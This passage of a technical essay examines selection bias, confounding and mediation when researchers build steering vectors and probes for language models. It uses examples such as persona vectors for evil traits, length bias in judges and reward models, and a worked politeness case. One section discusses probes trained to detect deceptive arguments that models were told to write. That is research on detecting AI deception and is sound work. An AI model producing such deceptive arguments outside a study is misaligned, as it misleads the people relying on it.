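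Some questions make a trait easier to express, so the question affects which responses pass the filter. One example in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, which gives an evil character an obvious answer. Suppose half the questions concern money, and evil responses pass 90% of the time on those and 30% of the time on the others. Then 75% of the remaining evil responses concern money. If every good response passes, only 50% of the good responses concern money, so the evil vector gains a component for money. This bias is inferred from the graph, and none of the papers discussed here appears to have measured it.

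The judge's biases can add components of their own. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for 12 kinds of bias, including length, authority, assertiveness and sentiment. In an experiment from *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), removing a direction from a model lowered an LLM judge's empathy score, but mostly by changing response length. A separate classifier's score fell even after adjustment for length. Filtering by that judge's score would therefore partly select for length.

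The coherence threshold is probably less of a problem because it applies to both sides. It tends to shift both means the same way, and the shift cancels in the subtraction. It cancels less well if one side fails the threshold more often. For instance, a prompt for constant jokes may produce more incoherent text than a prompt for serious answers, and the jokes that pass may be milder.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the same kind of filter to trace persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B. For each stage, they report the pass rate, which is the share of responses to the trait prompt that score at least 50 for the trait. Vectors from stages with low pass rates could steer as strongly as later ones, so a vector can still be useful after heavy filtering.

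Selection could still change what the vector represents. The earliest vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret as gradual refinement. Selection could contribute to this difference if the responses that pass the filter come from different questions at each stage. They also had a model label the kinds of evil in the responses used to compute the vectors, and sadism became more common early in training. Labelling the discarded responses too would show whether the model being trained had started to write more sadistic responses or whether a larger share of them passed the filter.

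### Uneven losses

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, give the most detailed account of what such a filter removes. They compute directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct for 385 personality scales, such as joyful to miserable. They generate 150 responses for each end of a scale, and GPT-4.1-mini scores each response from 0 to 100 on that scale. They keep responses that score below 30 for one end and above 70 for the other, and drop any scale with fewer than ten responses left at either end.

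On 54 of the scales, one end is morally worse than the other. When the prompt named only the trait, the worse end often had too few responses because Qwen refused to play it. Prompts that also named a fictional character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", solved this.

| What the prompt names | Scales with enough responses at both ends | Morally loaded scales whose harmful end ran short |
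|---|---|---|
| Trait | 255 of 402 | 18 of 54 |
| Character | 310 of 402 | 5 of 54 |
| Character and trait | 385 of 402 | 0 of 54 |

The characters may be a new confounder, because cunning and honest characters also differ in how they talk and which stories they come from. Geng and colleagues average over five characters at each end of a trait. Directions from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595 for the same trait and 0.003 for different traits, so much of each direction is specific to the trait, but the choice of characters also matters.

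They also compared the judge with four human annotators on 100 responses. By human consensus, 79% of the responses the filter would keep expressed the intended trait, 15% were ambiguous and 6% expressed the opposite. The reported error rates imply that about 63% of the sample expressed the trait before filtering, so the filter improved the labels but left them far from perfect.

Stricter filtering hardly affected their main result, about how the traits relate to each other. With tighter thresholds, or with only the 10 to 30 most extreme responses at each end, the matrix of similarities between traits had a correlation of at least 0.958 with the original. But they had saved activations only for responses that passed the first filter, so, as they acknowledge, the test can't rule out effects of that filter.

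### A filter on one side only

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's default Assistant character from other roles it can play. They generated 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles, and GPT-4.1-mini classified each response as fully, somewhat or not role-playing. The axis is the average default activation minus the average over the fully role-playing sets. The paper describes no filter for the default responses.

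A response counts as fully role-playing only if the model doesn't mention being an AI. Default responses may mention it, so the axis probably contains a component for talking about being an AI. This may be intended, since identifying as an AI is part of the Assistant's character, but it complicates one of their tests. They steered models away from the Assistant, asked questions such as "Who are you?" and found that the models adopted other roles more readily. A vector that only discouraged mentions of being an AI could produce some of that effect. Such a vector would be a weaker explanation for their finding that keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses.

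Lu and colleagues also computed separate vectors for the "somewhat" role-playing responses, in which the model still identifies as an AI. For each role, the difference between its "fully" and "somewhat" vectors should contain much of the AI-mention component. They could then measure how closely the axis aligns with this difference.

### Questions the model can answer

A false answer given out of ignorance isn't a lie, so datasets about lying often keep only questions that the model can answer correctly. For their persona dataset, von Klinski and colleagues dropped questions that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also had to confirm that the persona's answer clearly contradicted the facts. They kept only the 1,486 questions on which all three models passed.

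A question's difficulty and the model's willingness to play the persona both affect whether the filter keeps the question. But the filter keeps or removes each question together with all its answers, so the true and false answers are to the same questions, and difficulty can't differ between the two sets. The filter does narrow the dataset to well-known facts that a persona will flatly deny. Von Klinski and colleagues also aimed for equal numbers of questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no", which prevents an association between truth and "yes".

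The false answers might still be worded more emphatically, because a persona's answer has to contradict the facts clearly, while an ordinary answer only has to agree with them. The dataset is public, so anyone could check this.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes to tell the two apart. They filtered once before generating any arguments, using a model's ratings of how much each question relied on factual recall and how easily someone could persuade an expert of each option. They filtered again afterwards, using an evaluator to check whether each argument supported its assigned option, avoided mentioning the others and used persuasive, formal language.

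Requiring arguments to be persuasive could bias the dataset. It is presumably harder to argue persuasively for a false answer, so the deceptive arguments that pass would tend to come from questions with a plausible wrong option. Boxo and colleagues found that models followed the instructions less well when arguing deceptively, which suggests that the filter removes more deceptive arguments than honest ones. A probe could then learn to recognise certain kinds of question. Comparing the questions behind the remaining honest and deceptive arguments would test for this bias.

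To check that their probes had learned deception and not something correlated with it, they applied INLP, the repeated projection described earlier. In some models they found nearly 100 directions that could separate the arguments. These models might represent deception in many ways, but we would also expect many directions if the arguments differed in many covariates.

### Successes against failures

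Some methods use success as the label, putting successful responses in one set and failures in the other. No responses need to be discarded, but every cause of success will differ between the sets. If models succeed more often on easy questions, for example, difficulty is a confounder. Kaneko and colleagues avoid this by pairing truthful and untruthful answers to the same question.

In *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues use pairs of texts, one showing successful steering and the other unsuccessful, to choose which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) to steer. They estimate how much intervening on each head would change the difference in probability between the two texts. If the successful texts are also longer or more fluent, a head that controls length or fluency may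 rank highly.

Their later version, *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), builds each pair from two prompts that differ in a single token, such as "prose" or "verse". A judge model then checks that the responses differ as intended. For the verse task, it judges whether a response is in verse, which comes close to testing the concept alone. For sycophancy, it judges which of two critiques offers more suggestions or points out more flaws. A longer critique is more likely to be chosen, even if it isn't less sycophantic.

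### The case for filtering

Unfiltered labels can be worse than filtered ones. If some replies in the polite set are ordinary curt replies, they shorten the politeness vector without changing its direction. But failed replies often have properties of their own. When Qwen refuses to act cruelly, for example, an unfiltered cruelty vector would contain a refusal component. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider filtering necessary to get a meaningful direction at all, especially early in training, when much of the output is incoherent.

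*Genesis Steering* proves a condition under which filtering helps. Suppose half the replies in the polite set are genuinely polite, and a filter keeps 80% of the genuine ones and 10% of the failures. Failures then make up 11% of the set instead of 50%, and the bias they cause shrinks by 78%. The proof assumes that the filter doesn't change the average activation of either the genuine replies or the failures. A filter that favours long replies breaks this assumption. The paper's own filter ranks examples by how likely the model is to have trained on them. On Tülu-3-8B, the top-ranked examples gave vectors about as good as those from random samples of the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they gave worse vectors than the random samples did.

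Other comparisons favour selection. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that weighting examples by the model's behaviour, a softer kind of filter, consistently gave better vectors than weighting them equally. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* has the most informative comparison. It builds on SEAL, which uses keywords such as "wait" to find paragraphs where a model reflects or changes approach, then contrasts them with ordinary reasoning. The new filter restarts the model ten times from just before each such paragraph and keeps the paragraph if the behaviour returns at least eight times. Of 541 paragraphs, 36 passed, and for 292 the behaviour never returned.

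| Reflective paragraphs used | Accuracy on 500 maths problems |
|---|---|
| All 541 | 42.6% |
| 36 at random, average of five draws | 42.5% |
| All, weighted by how often the behaviour returned | 44.8% |
| The 36 that passed | 49.6% |

The paper's explanation is that unstable paragraphs dilute the signal, which makes the vector more sensitive to noise. It estimates that the filter makes the signal 5.4 times as strong. But using 36 paragraphs instead of 541 makes the random error about 3.9 times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of only about 1.4. If noise were the main problem, the 36 random paragraphs should have done much worse than the full set, yet they did equally well. The filter therefore probably changed what the vector represents on average.

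The filter may have improved the vector as intended, by raising the share of real reflection. The paper notes that reflective paragraphs tend to come at harder points in the reasoning, so the unfiltered vector may combine a little reflection with a component for difficulty. But if the stable paragraphs differ from the others in difficulty or position, the filter changed that component too. The paper doesn't appear to compare the two groups on these properties.

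We can't tell from accuracy which of these explanations is right. The test allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, and the unsteered model solved 18.2% of the problems under that limit but 60.8% with 4,096 tokens, so anything that shortens the reasoning should raise the score. With the longer limit, filtering plus the projection described earlier still beat SEAL by five points, but its answers were also about 9% shorter.

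### How to check a filter

A team that saves its rejected texts can compute the direction with and without the filter and measure the angle between the two directions. Comparing their steering scores isn't enough, because very different vectors can steer equally well. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports that dropping the steering vectors with the lowest judge scores left its findings unchanged. This check guards against bad vectors but doesn't test how the choice of texts affected the remaining vectors.

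A large angle doesn't prove bias, since a useful filter should change the vector. The team should also compare the covariates on each side before and after filtering. A shift in the mix of questions is a clear warning, because the trait in a response can't have caused the question. A wider length gap is harder to interpret, because removing failed, curt replies from the polite set will make the average polite reply longer even if the judge ignores length. None of the pipelines discussed here appears to report this comparison, so we don't know how large their selection bias is.

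The team should also report how many texts each side loses, because these losses limit the possible bias. If a filter removes a fraction d of one side, the share of that side with any given property can change by at most d, so the gap between the sides can change by at most the sum of their two losses. A filter that removes 3% of one side and 5% of the other can't change a topic gap by more than 0.08. The rating filter in the earlier example removed half of the curt replies and created a gap of 0.5, the largest that loss allows. Geng and colleagues' minimum of ten responses out of 150 allows a loss of 93%, and Lu and colleagues' minimum of ten out of 1,200 allows more than 99%, so these minimums give almost no protection.

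If the mix of questions has shifted, the team can drop both responses to a question whenever either fails, or reweight the responses so that each question counts equally on both sides. Neither fix helps if the judge favours long responses. To test for that, the team can pad some responses with neutral text and have the judge score them again.

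## Length, tone and vocabulary: deciding the role of each

Length, tone and vocabulary can each be a confounder for one concept and a mediator for another, and a filter can make any of them a collider. The table gives one example of each case.

| Covariate | Confounder | Mediator | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | For truthfulness, if the true statements come from encyclopedias and the false ones from short posts | For politeness, because thanks and apologies take up space | For politeness, if the team drops every reply over sixty words |
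| Tone | For the helpfulness of product reviews, if people who buy books are more cheerful and also quicker to call a review helpful | For flattery, because flatterers write with enthusiasm | For criticism, if the team discards angry reviews |
| Vocabulary | For politeness, if refund complaints draw more apologies and more words about money | For writing aimed at children, because authors choose simpler words | For politeness, if the team searches for replies that contain "sorry" |

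The filters in the last column work like the earlier filter on ratings. A reply may contain "sorry" because the writer is polite or because the reply gives bad news, so the curt replies found by searching for "sorry" will mostly be refusals, such as "Sorry, no refunds." The politeness vector then points partly away from bad news. A sixty-word limit removes more of the detailed replies from the polite set than from the curt set. Discarding angry reviews leaves criticism of minor faults, because serious faults make people angry.

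### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The fullest debate about length concerns judges and reward models. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to train other models. Judges and reward models often favour long answers, and researchers disagree about how much of that preference is a mistake.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model and a fixed baseline answer the same 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges which answer is better. The model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

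log-odds that the model wins = model term + length term + instruction term.

The length term is a coefficient times the difference in length, rescaled so that huge differences count for little more than large ones. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline. The length term is then set to zero and the predicted win probabilities are averaged.

Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder in their abstract, but their causal graph correctly treats it as a mediator. The choice of model influences the length of the answer, which influences the judge. Both models answer the same instructions, so nothing confounds the comparison, and the raw win rate estimates the total effect of the choice of model on the judge's preference. The length-controlled win rate estimates a direct effect, which Dubois and colleagues want because developers can raise the raw win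 rate just by making a model wordier.

When the baseline model was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Arena votes reflect any preference people have for long answers, so the higher correlation suggests that the judge favored long answers more than people do. It doesn't imply that length should count for nothing.

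Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own measure. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the only answers left at equal length were good ones. Length had become a collider, since both the cutting rule and the quality of the answer determined it. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%. Cutting the answers also raised a stratified measure by 40.8 points. That measure, the closest analogue to balancing a dataset, averages the win rate on longer answers with the win rate on shorter ones. A contrastive dataset has the same weakness whenever quality influences which texts end up at the matched length.

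*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) still controls for length, using the method built into a newer benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2. *Detection != Reliable Control* applies a similar regression to the experiment described earlier, in which removing an empathy direction lowered a judge's score mostly by shortening the replies. Gemma's replies averaged 66 words after this removal, compared with 100 after random directions were removed. The judge's score for understanding fell by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or by a non-significant 0.13 with length and prompt held fixed. The adjusted figures involve some extrapolation, because removing the empathy direction almost always shortened the reply and left few pairs of equal length.

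### Rewriting twice

A researcher can also change the length of an answer instead of adjusting for it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to rewrite answers and measures how reward models respond to length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness.

Rewriting a text to change one attribute can change others too. In one test, Reber and colleagues added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6, so beginning with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points. RATE adds a second rewrite, which changes the first one back. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect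 of zero.

The method assumes that the side effects have the same distribution whichever way GPT-4o changes the text, and that they add to the score without interacting with the property under study.

In a second test, Reber and colleagues measured how length affects the output of a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model. They selected film reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The unadjusted difference in classifier output between long and short reviews grew with the correlation, while RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero.

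On real reward models, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of comparing different answers. In one of their examples, a short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134, GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and its shortened rewrite of that longer version scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length falls from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. But the shortened rewrite kept the tidier formatting and some of the explanation that GPT-4o had added, so RATE may understate how much an answer gains by saying more.

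The two methods estimate different effects. In AlpacaEval, the cause is the choice of model, and length is a mediator that the regression holds fixed. In RATE's tests of length, length is the cause. When RATE studies a property such as helpfulness, it aims for a direct effect, because it instructs GPT-4o to change nothing else.

Double rewriting cancels only the changes that the rewriter makes in both directions. If GPT-4o lengthens replies when it makes them polite and shortens them when it makes them curt, the difference in length remains, which is useful to a team that wants the total effect. Suppose the rewriter also adds its own style, **s**, to everything it rewrites. Subtracting the original curt replies from their polite rewrites gives **a** + 0.6**b** + **s**. If the team has the polite versions rewritten as curt and subtracts those instead, **s** cancels, leaving **a** + 0.6**b**.

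### Padding and substance

A text can be longer because it contains more information or because it repeats itself. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does.

Some judges distinguish padding from added content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers padded with filler. Gemini Pro, Llama and Flash preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five nearly always chose the complete answer.

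In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. For 300 of them, the researchers generated a new version of the worse document that was longer than the better one, and asked the same lawyers to judge again. The lawyers' preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the new versions reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, length accounts for about two thirds of the better document's original lead over 50%. But a longer document may also contain more useful analysis, so Yang and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the lawyers favoured length itself or the substance that came with it.

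*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) controlled length by regenerating summaries until they were close to a target word count. The longer summary's share of wins fell from about 74% to about 57%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether the ideal correlation between length and preference is zero, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

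A team balancing length has to make the same distinction. Adding explanation to the curt replies gives the politeness vector the "less detail" component described earlier, while adding filler may give it a "less filler" component.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, isolated a length direction in reward models. They took correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had Llama expand them to an average of 477. They then subtracted the mean activations of one set from those of the other, so the question and the correctness of the answer were held fixed. An older reward model scored the long versions higher, but several newer ones scored them so much lower that a concise wrong answer sometimes beat a long correct one. Removing the direction reduced both errors without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. *Factored Causal Representation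 Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that baseline reward models penalised long maths answers. The sign of a length bias can differ between reward models, so a team has to measure it.

Removing length can also make other behavior worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. The danger is probably smaller for a direction than in training, where the model is optimized for reward, but a team should still measure more than the covariate it balanced.

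### Tone from the source and tone from the concept

Tone often depends on who wrote the text. In the table's example, from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes. They also describe how tone can be a cause, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which other shoppers then find more helpful.

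Both can happen in one dataset, and the team can separate them by comparing texts within each source. Suppose 80% of the polite replies and 20% of the curt ones come from a help desk, and the rest come from a forum. The table shows how many of the replies sound cheerful.

| Source | Polite replies that sound cheerful | Curt replies that sound cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 90% | 70% |
| Forum | 50% | 30% |
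| Both together | 82% | 38% |

The overall gap is 0.44, but the gap within each source is 0.2. If nothing else confounds the comparison, politeness causes the 0.2 and the choice of sources adds the rest. Balancing the source then leaves a gap of 0.2, which is the total effect of politeness.

Balancing tone directly would be worse because it would remove the part of the tone difference that politeness causes. It would also leave about three quarters of the gap in source, along with any differences in formatting or jargon between the help desk and the forum.

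Comparing replies within each source fails if each source supplies only one side of the contrast. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) discusses a well-known human preference dataset with a "helpful" half and a "harmless" half. In that dataset, the kind of prompt perfectly predicts the standard people applied to the answers, so no reweighting can separate the two. A team whose polite replies all come from the help desk and whose curt replies all come from the forum has to write new replies.

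It is unclear whether some concepts are separate from tone. *Detection != Reliable Control* steered Qwen with a direction for emotional resonance, and a classifier's empathy score rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2. The paper grants that the model may only have added emotional language, which raises the classifier's score. Six volunteers couldn't resolve this, because they did barely better than chance even on pairs of replies written to differ in warmth.

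The same paper shows one way to hold tone fixed by hand. It uses 16 pairs of replies, and both replies in a pair have the same warm opening and closing. In the middle, one reply names the person's particular experience and the other gives a generic acknowledgement. This works because understanding and warmth can vary separately.

Editing a text's tone works badly when the text has none. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make neutral questions positive and then negative again. A question about folding clothes so that they are always the same size became one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". They therefore avoid datasets in which the property being edited doesn't apply to every text.

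### Words that belong to the concept

Vocabulary raises a further problem because some words are part of the concept itself. A causal arrow from politeness to "thank you" implies that one could be changed without the other. That is possible for a single phrase, but a reply with every courteous expression removed would no longer be polite. Asking how much of the effect of politeness passes through courteous language is a bit like asking how being a bachelor affects being unmarried. Neither "mediator" nor "confounder" fits courteous language as a whole, so the team has to define the concept before deciding what to balance.

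Joshi and colleagues offer a useful test. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with both the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

These two measures make precise the earlier distinction between irrelevant features, which score low on both, and necessary ones such as "not", which score high on necessity and low on sufficiency. "Thank you" is probably necessary to many polite replies, which would sound curt without it, but it isn't sufficient, since "Thank you for nothing" is rude. "Refund" is irrelevant, because replacing it with "replacement" leaves a reply just as polite.

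Joshi and colleagues tested how balancing the training data affects an irrelevant feature and a necessary one in a classifier that judges how two sentences relate. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks, which they had added mostly to sentences with one label. After training on balanced data, a measure of how easily a probe could recover this feature fell from 47.6 to 10.2. For the necessary feature, word overlap between the sentences, the measure changed only from 3.5 to 3.6. Balancing had removed the overall correlation between overlap and label, but the classifier still needed overlap in combination with other features.

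Difference-in-means cancels the additive contribution of a phrase that is equally common in both classes, so balancing a necessary word can damage a concept direction more than it damages a trained classifier.

Researchers disagree about which words should be uninformative. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two views of spurious correlation. In the first, every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious, so a good dataset has none. In the second, which comes from causal inference, a correlation is spurious only if no direct causal link explains it. Joshi and colleagues report that, in the paper's toy example, meeting either standard doesn't guarantee meeting the other. They add that neither standard suits necessary features, because the label depends on them.

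What the team should do with "thank you" depends on how it defines politeness:

- If politeness means using courteous phrases, the phrases are the concept, and balancing them removes what the team wants to measure.
- If politeness means showing consideration in any form, the polite set should include considerate replies without stock phrases, and the curt set should include rude replies with them. The phrases then become more evenly distributed because the definition requires it.
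- If politeness means what writers do when someone tells them to be polite, every change in wording is part of the total effect.

To find out which words matter, the team can list those whose frequency differs most between the two sets, replace each one in a sample of replies and ask annotators whether the reply is still polite. If the answer often changes, the word is part of politeness as the annotators understand it. If it rarely changes, the team should look for why the word is more common in one set. A word can be more common both because it is part of the concept and because of how the data was written. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "not" in sentence pairs that contradict each other, which is there partly because the contradiction needs it and partly because crowdworkers often negated a sentence to make one.

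### Purpose and the choice of effect

Once the team has defined the concept, its purpose determines whether to measure the total or the direct effect. For the politeness example, the choices for length are:

| Purpose | Effect needed | What to do about length |
|---|---|---|
| Detect curt replies in one stable workflow | Neither, because prediction is enough | Leave it, and watch whether the correlation holds |
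| Detect curt replies across email, chat and text messages | Direct | Balance length and detail |
| Make replies politer, at whatever length comes naturally | Total | Leave it |
| Make replies politer without making them longer | Direct | Balance length and detail |
| Claim that a model represents politeness separately from length | Direct | Balance length and detail, then test on texts that reverse the correlation |

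Sometimes the mediated part of an effect matters most. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that assistants left out critical information more often when they had stored a user's preference for short answers, mostly because their answers were shorter. One model's median answer fell from 478 words to 84. Someone deciding whether to store such preferences needs the total effect, because comparing only answers of equal length would hide most of the harm.

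For detection, Veitch and colleagues show that the causal graph also determines what kind of independence to demand. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a property Z if its output would stay the same when Z alone changes. Nobody observes the same text with a different Z, so they derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet on ordinary data:

- If the label causes the text, the output must be independent of Z among texts with the same label.
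- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to Z, the output must be independent of Z across all texts.
- If the text causes the label, and the way someone selected the texts links the label to Z, the output must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. This case also requires that the parts of the text that Z influences tell us nothing further about the label.

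In the coin-toss data, the label comes first, since a writer is told to be polite and then writes the reply. Politeness also affects length. Veitch and colleagues' graphs don't include that arrow, but the first condition still follows if nothing else links politeness and length. Of the long replies, 80% are polite, compared with 20% of the short ones, so a perfect detector's output averages 0.8 on long replies and 0.2 on short ones. The detector meets the condition within each label but not across all texts. Forcing its output to be unrelated to length across all texts would make it less accurate.

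The condition could be different if annotators had labelled finished replies, because the text would then cause the label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats reward models this way, since people read the answers before choosing between them, and trains the reward to be independent of length across all answers. This constraint is reasonable if the correlation between length and preference comes from confounding, but too strict if people prefer long answers because they have more content.

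In Veitch and colleagues' experiments, enforcing the wrong condition could be worse than enforcing none. They attached an artificial marker to "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, where the star rating causes the text. Changing the marker flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions with the correct condition, but at least 2.8% with the wrong one. When they used product category as the label and sentiment as Z, enforcing the wrong condition made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no condition.

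Invariance can also reduce accuracy. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier ignores every part of the text that Z influences, even a part that would help everywhere. A length-invariant politeness detector, for example, can't use a longer reply as evidence that the writer took more trouble. That loss is reasonable if the detector has to work on text messages, but unnecessary if every reply comes from the same help desk.

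### A procedure for the politeness team

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer customers more politely. The team could proceed as follows:

1. State the purpose. The company wants to steer, and doesn't mind longer replies if politeness is what lengthens them, so it needs the total effect. It defines politeness as what its support staff do when asked to be polite.
2. Draw the graph. The customer's message influences the topic and how polite the reply is. Politeness influences length and cheerfulness, and so does the source of the text. Detail influences length. Politeness and correctness both influence the customer's rating.
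3. Assign roles. Topic and source need balancing. Length and cheerfulness are mediators, and the rating is a collider. Thanks and apologies are part of the concept.
4. Build the data. The same staff answer 500 messages twice, once politely and once curtly, with the same facts. The team lets length vary and doesn't filter by rating. It also builds a second set of pairs, with equal length and equal amounts of explanation.
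5. Compute a direction from each set and measure the angle between the two. Directions from random halves of the first set show how large an angle chance alone would produce.
6. Test both directions on texts in which the curt reply is longer than the polite one.

If a language model writes the second set, the team shouldn't rely on it to follow a word count. In the tests on summaries described earlier, between 7% and 60% of first drafts were within 10% of the target length, depending on the model. The fix was to regenerate each draft up to 100 times and keep the closest one if none qualified. Dropping the failures instead would select for messages that are easy to answer at that length.

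The team can also compute a length direction as Fein and colleagues did, from long and short replies that are equally polite. The difference between the two politeness directions should point roughly along this length direction. If it doesn't, the second set probably differs from the first in more than length.

For step 6, the team can use Yang and colleagues' formula, which reverses the length gap while keeping its size. If the polite reply has 60 words and the curt one has 40, the new curt reply should have 2 × 60 − 40 = 80 words. Two versions are worth making, one with filler and one with more explanation, because they test different things.

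The additive model predicts how well each direction will work as a detector. Suppose the first direction is **a** + 0.6**b** and the second is **a**, where **a** and **b** have equal norms. The first direction gives a short polite reply a score of 1 and a long curt reply a score of 0.6, which ranks them correctly. If the norm of **b** is three times that of **a**, the long curt reply scores 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and the ranking reverses. The second direction gives the polite reply a score of 1 and the curt reply a score of 0 in both cases.

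A reversed ranking would rule out the first direction as a detector for text messages. It wouldn't count against using that direction for steering, because the reversed texts break the link between politeness and length, which the total effect includes on purpose. The steering test should use the chatbot's replies instead. Suppose asking staff to be polite adds an average of 12 words to a reply. If steering makes the chatbot's replies more polite by the same amount, it should also make them about 12 words longer. If it adds 40 words, the vector probably contains length from another source. If it doesn't add any, the vector may have lost the mediated part.

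The team should also steer the chatbot on prompts that ask for a one-sentence answer, where it has to show politeness without writing a longer reply. Following Lamparth and colleagues, the team should check the replies for changes in confidence and accuracy.

### Is the graph guesswork?

One objection is that the team made up the causal graph. Researchers who have studied length for years don't agree on one. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates data in which a hidden variable, user engagement, causes both quality and length. *CoLD* (2025) gives correctness and length separate arrows into a reward model's score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that changing a quality that matters doesn't change the spurious ones, which rules out mediators.

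Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because these papers concern different causes. The choice of model influences length, and a maths answer can be wrong at any length. The rest is real, and no statistic computed from the collected texts can settle it.

A team that refuses to draw a causal graph still makes causal assumptions when it chooses which covariates to balance. If it balances every covariate it can measure, it assumes that none is a collider or a mediator it wants to keep, and if it balances none, it assumes there is no confounding. Drawing the graph at least lets other people see which arrows the team has assumed and identify any that are wrong.

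The team can also determine many of the arrows without guessing. The customer wrote before the staff replied, so the reply can't have caused the topic. The team wrote the filters, so it knows what they depend on. It can test the doubtful arrows by tossing a coin for each message or by running the earlier null check on the messages alone.

Sometimes controlling for length makes little difference. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) adjusted its bias scores for length because some of the sentences it compared were shorter than others. The adjustment changed the stereotype scores by at most 0.11 and accuracy on a set of moral comparisons by at most 0.03. If the directions a team computes with and without balancing length differ no more than directions computed from two random halves of the data, the team can use either.

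The objection is much stronger against direct effects than against total ones. Deciding politeness by coin toss balances, on average, everything that came before the decision, including properties that nobody thought to put in the graph. Every consequence of politeness belongs to the total effect, whether or not anyone listed it, so the team could leave out most of the graph and still get the right direction. For a direct effect, the team has to name the mediators it wants to hold fixed and find everything else that influences both those mediators and the activation.
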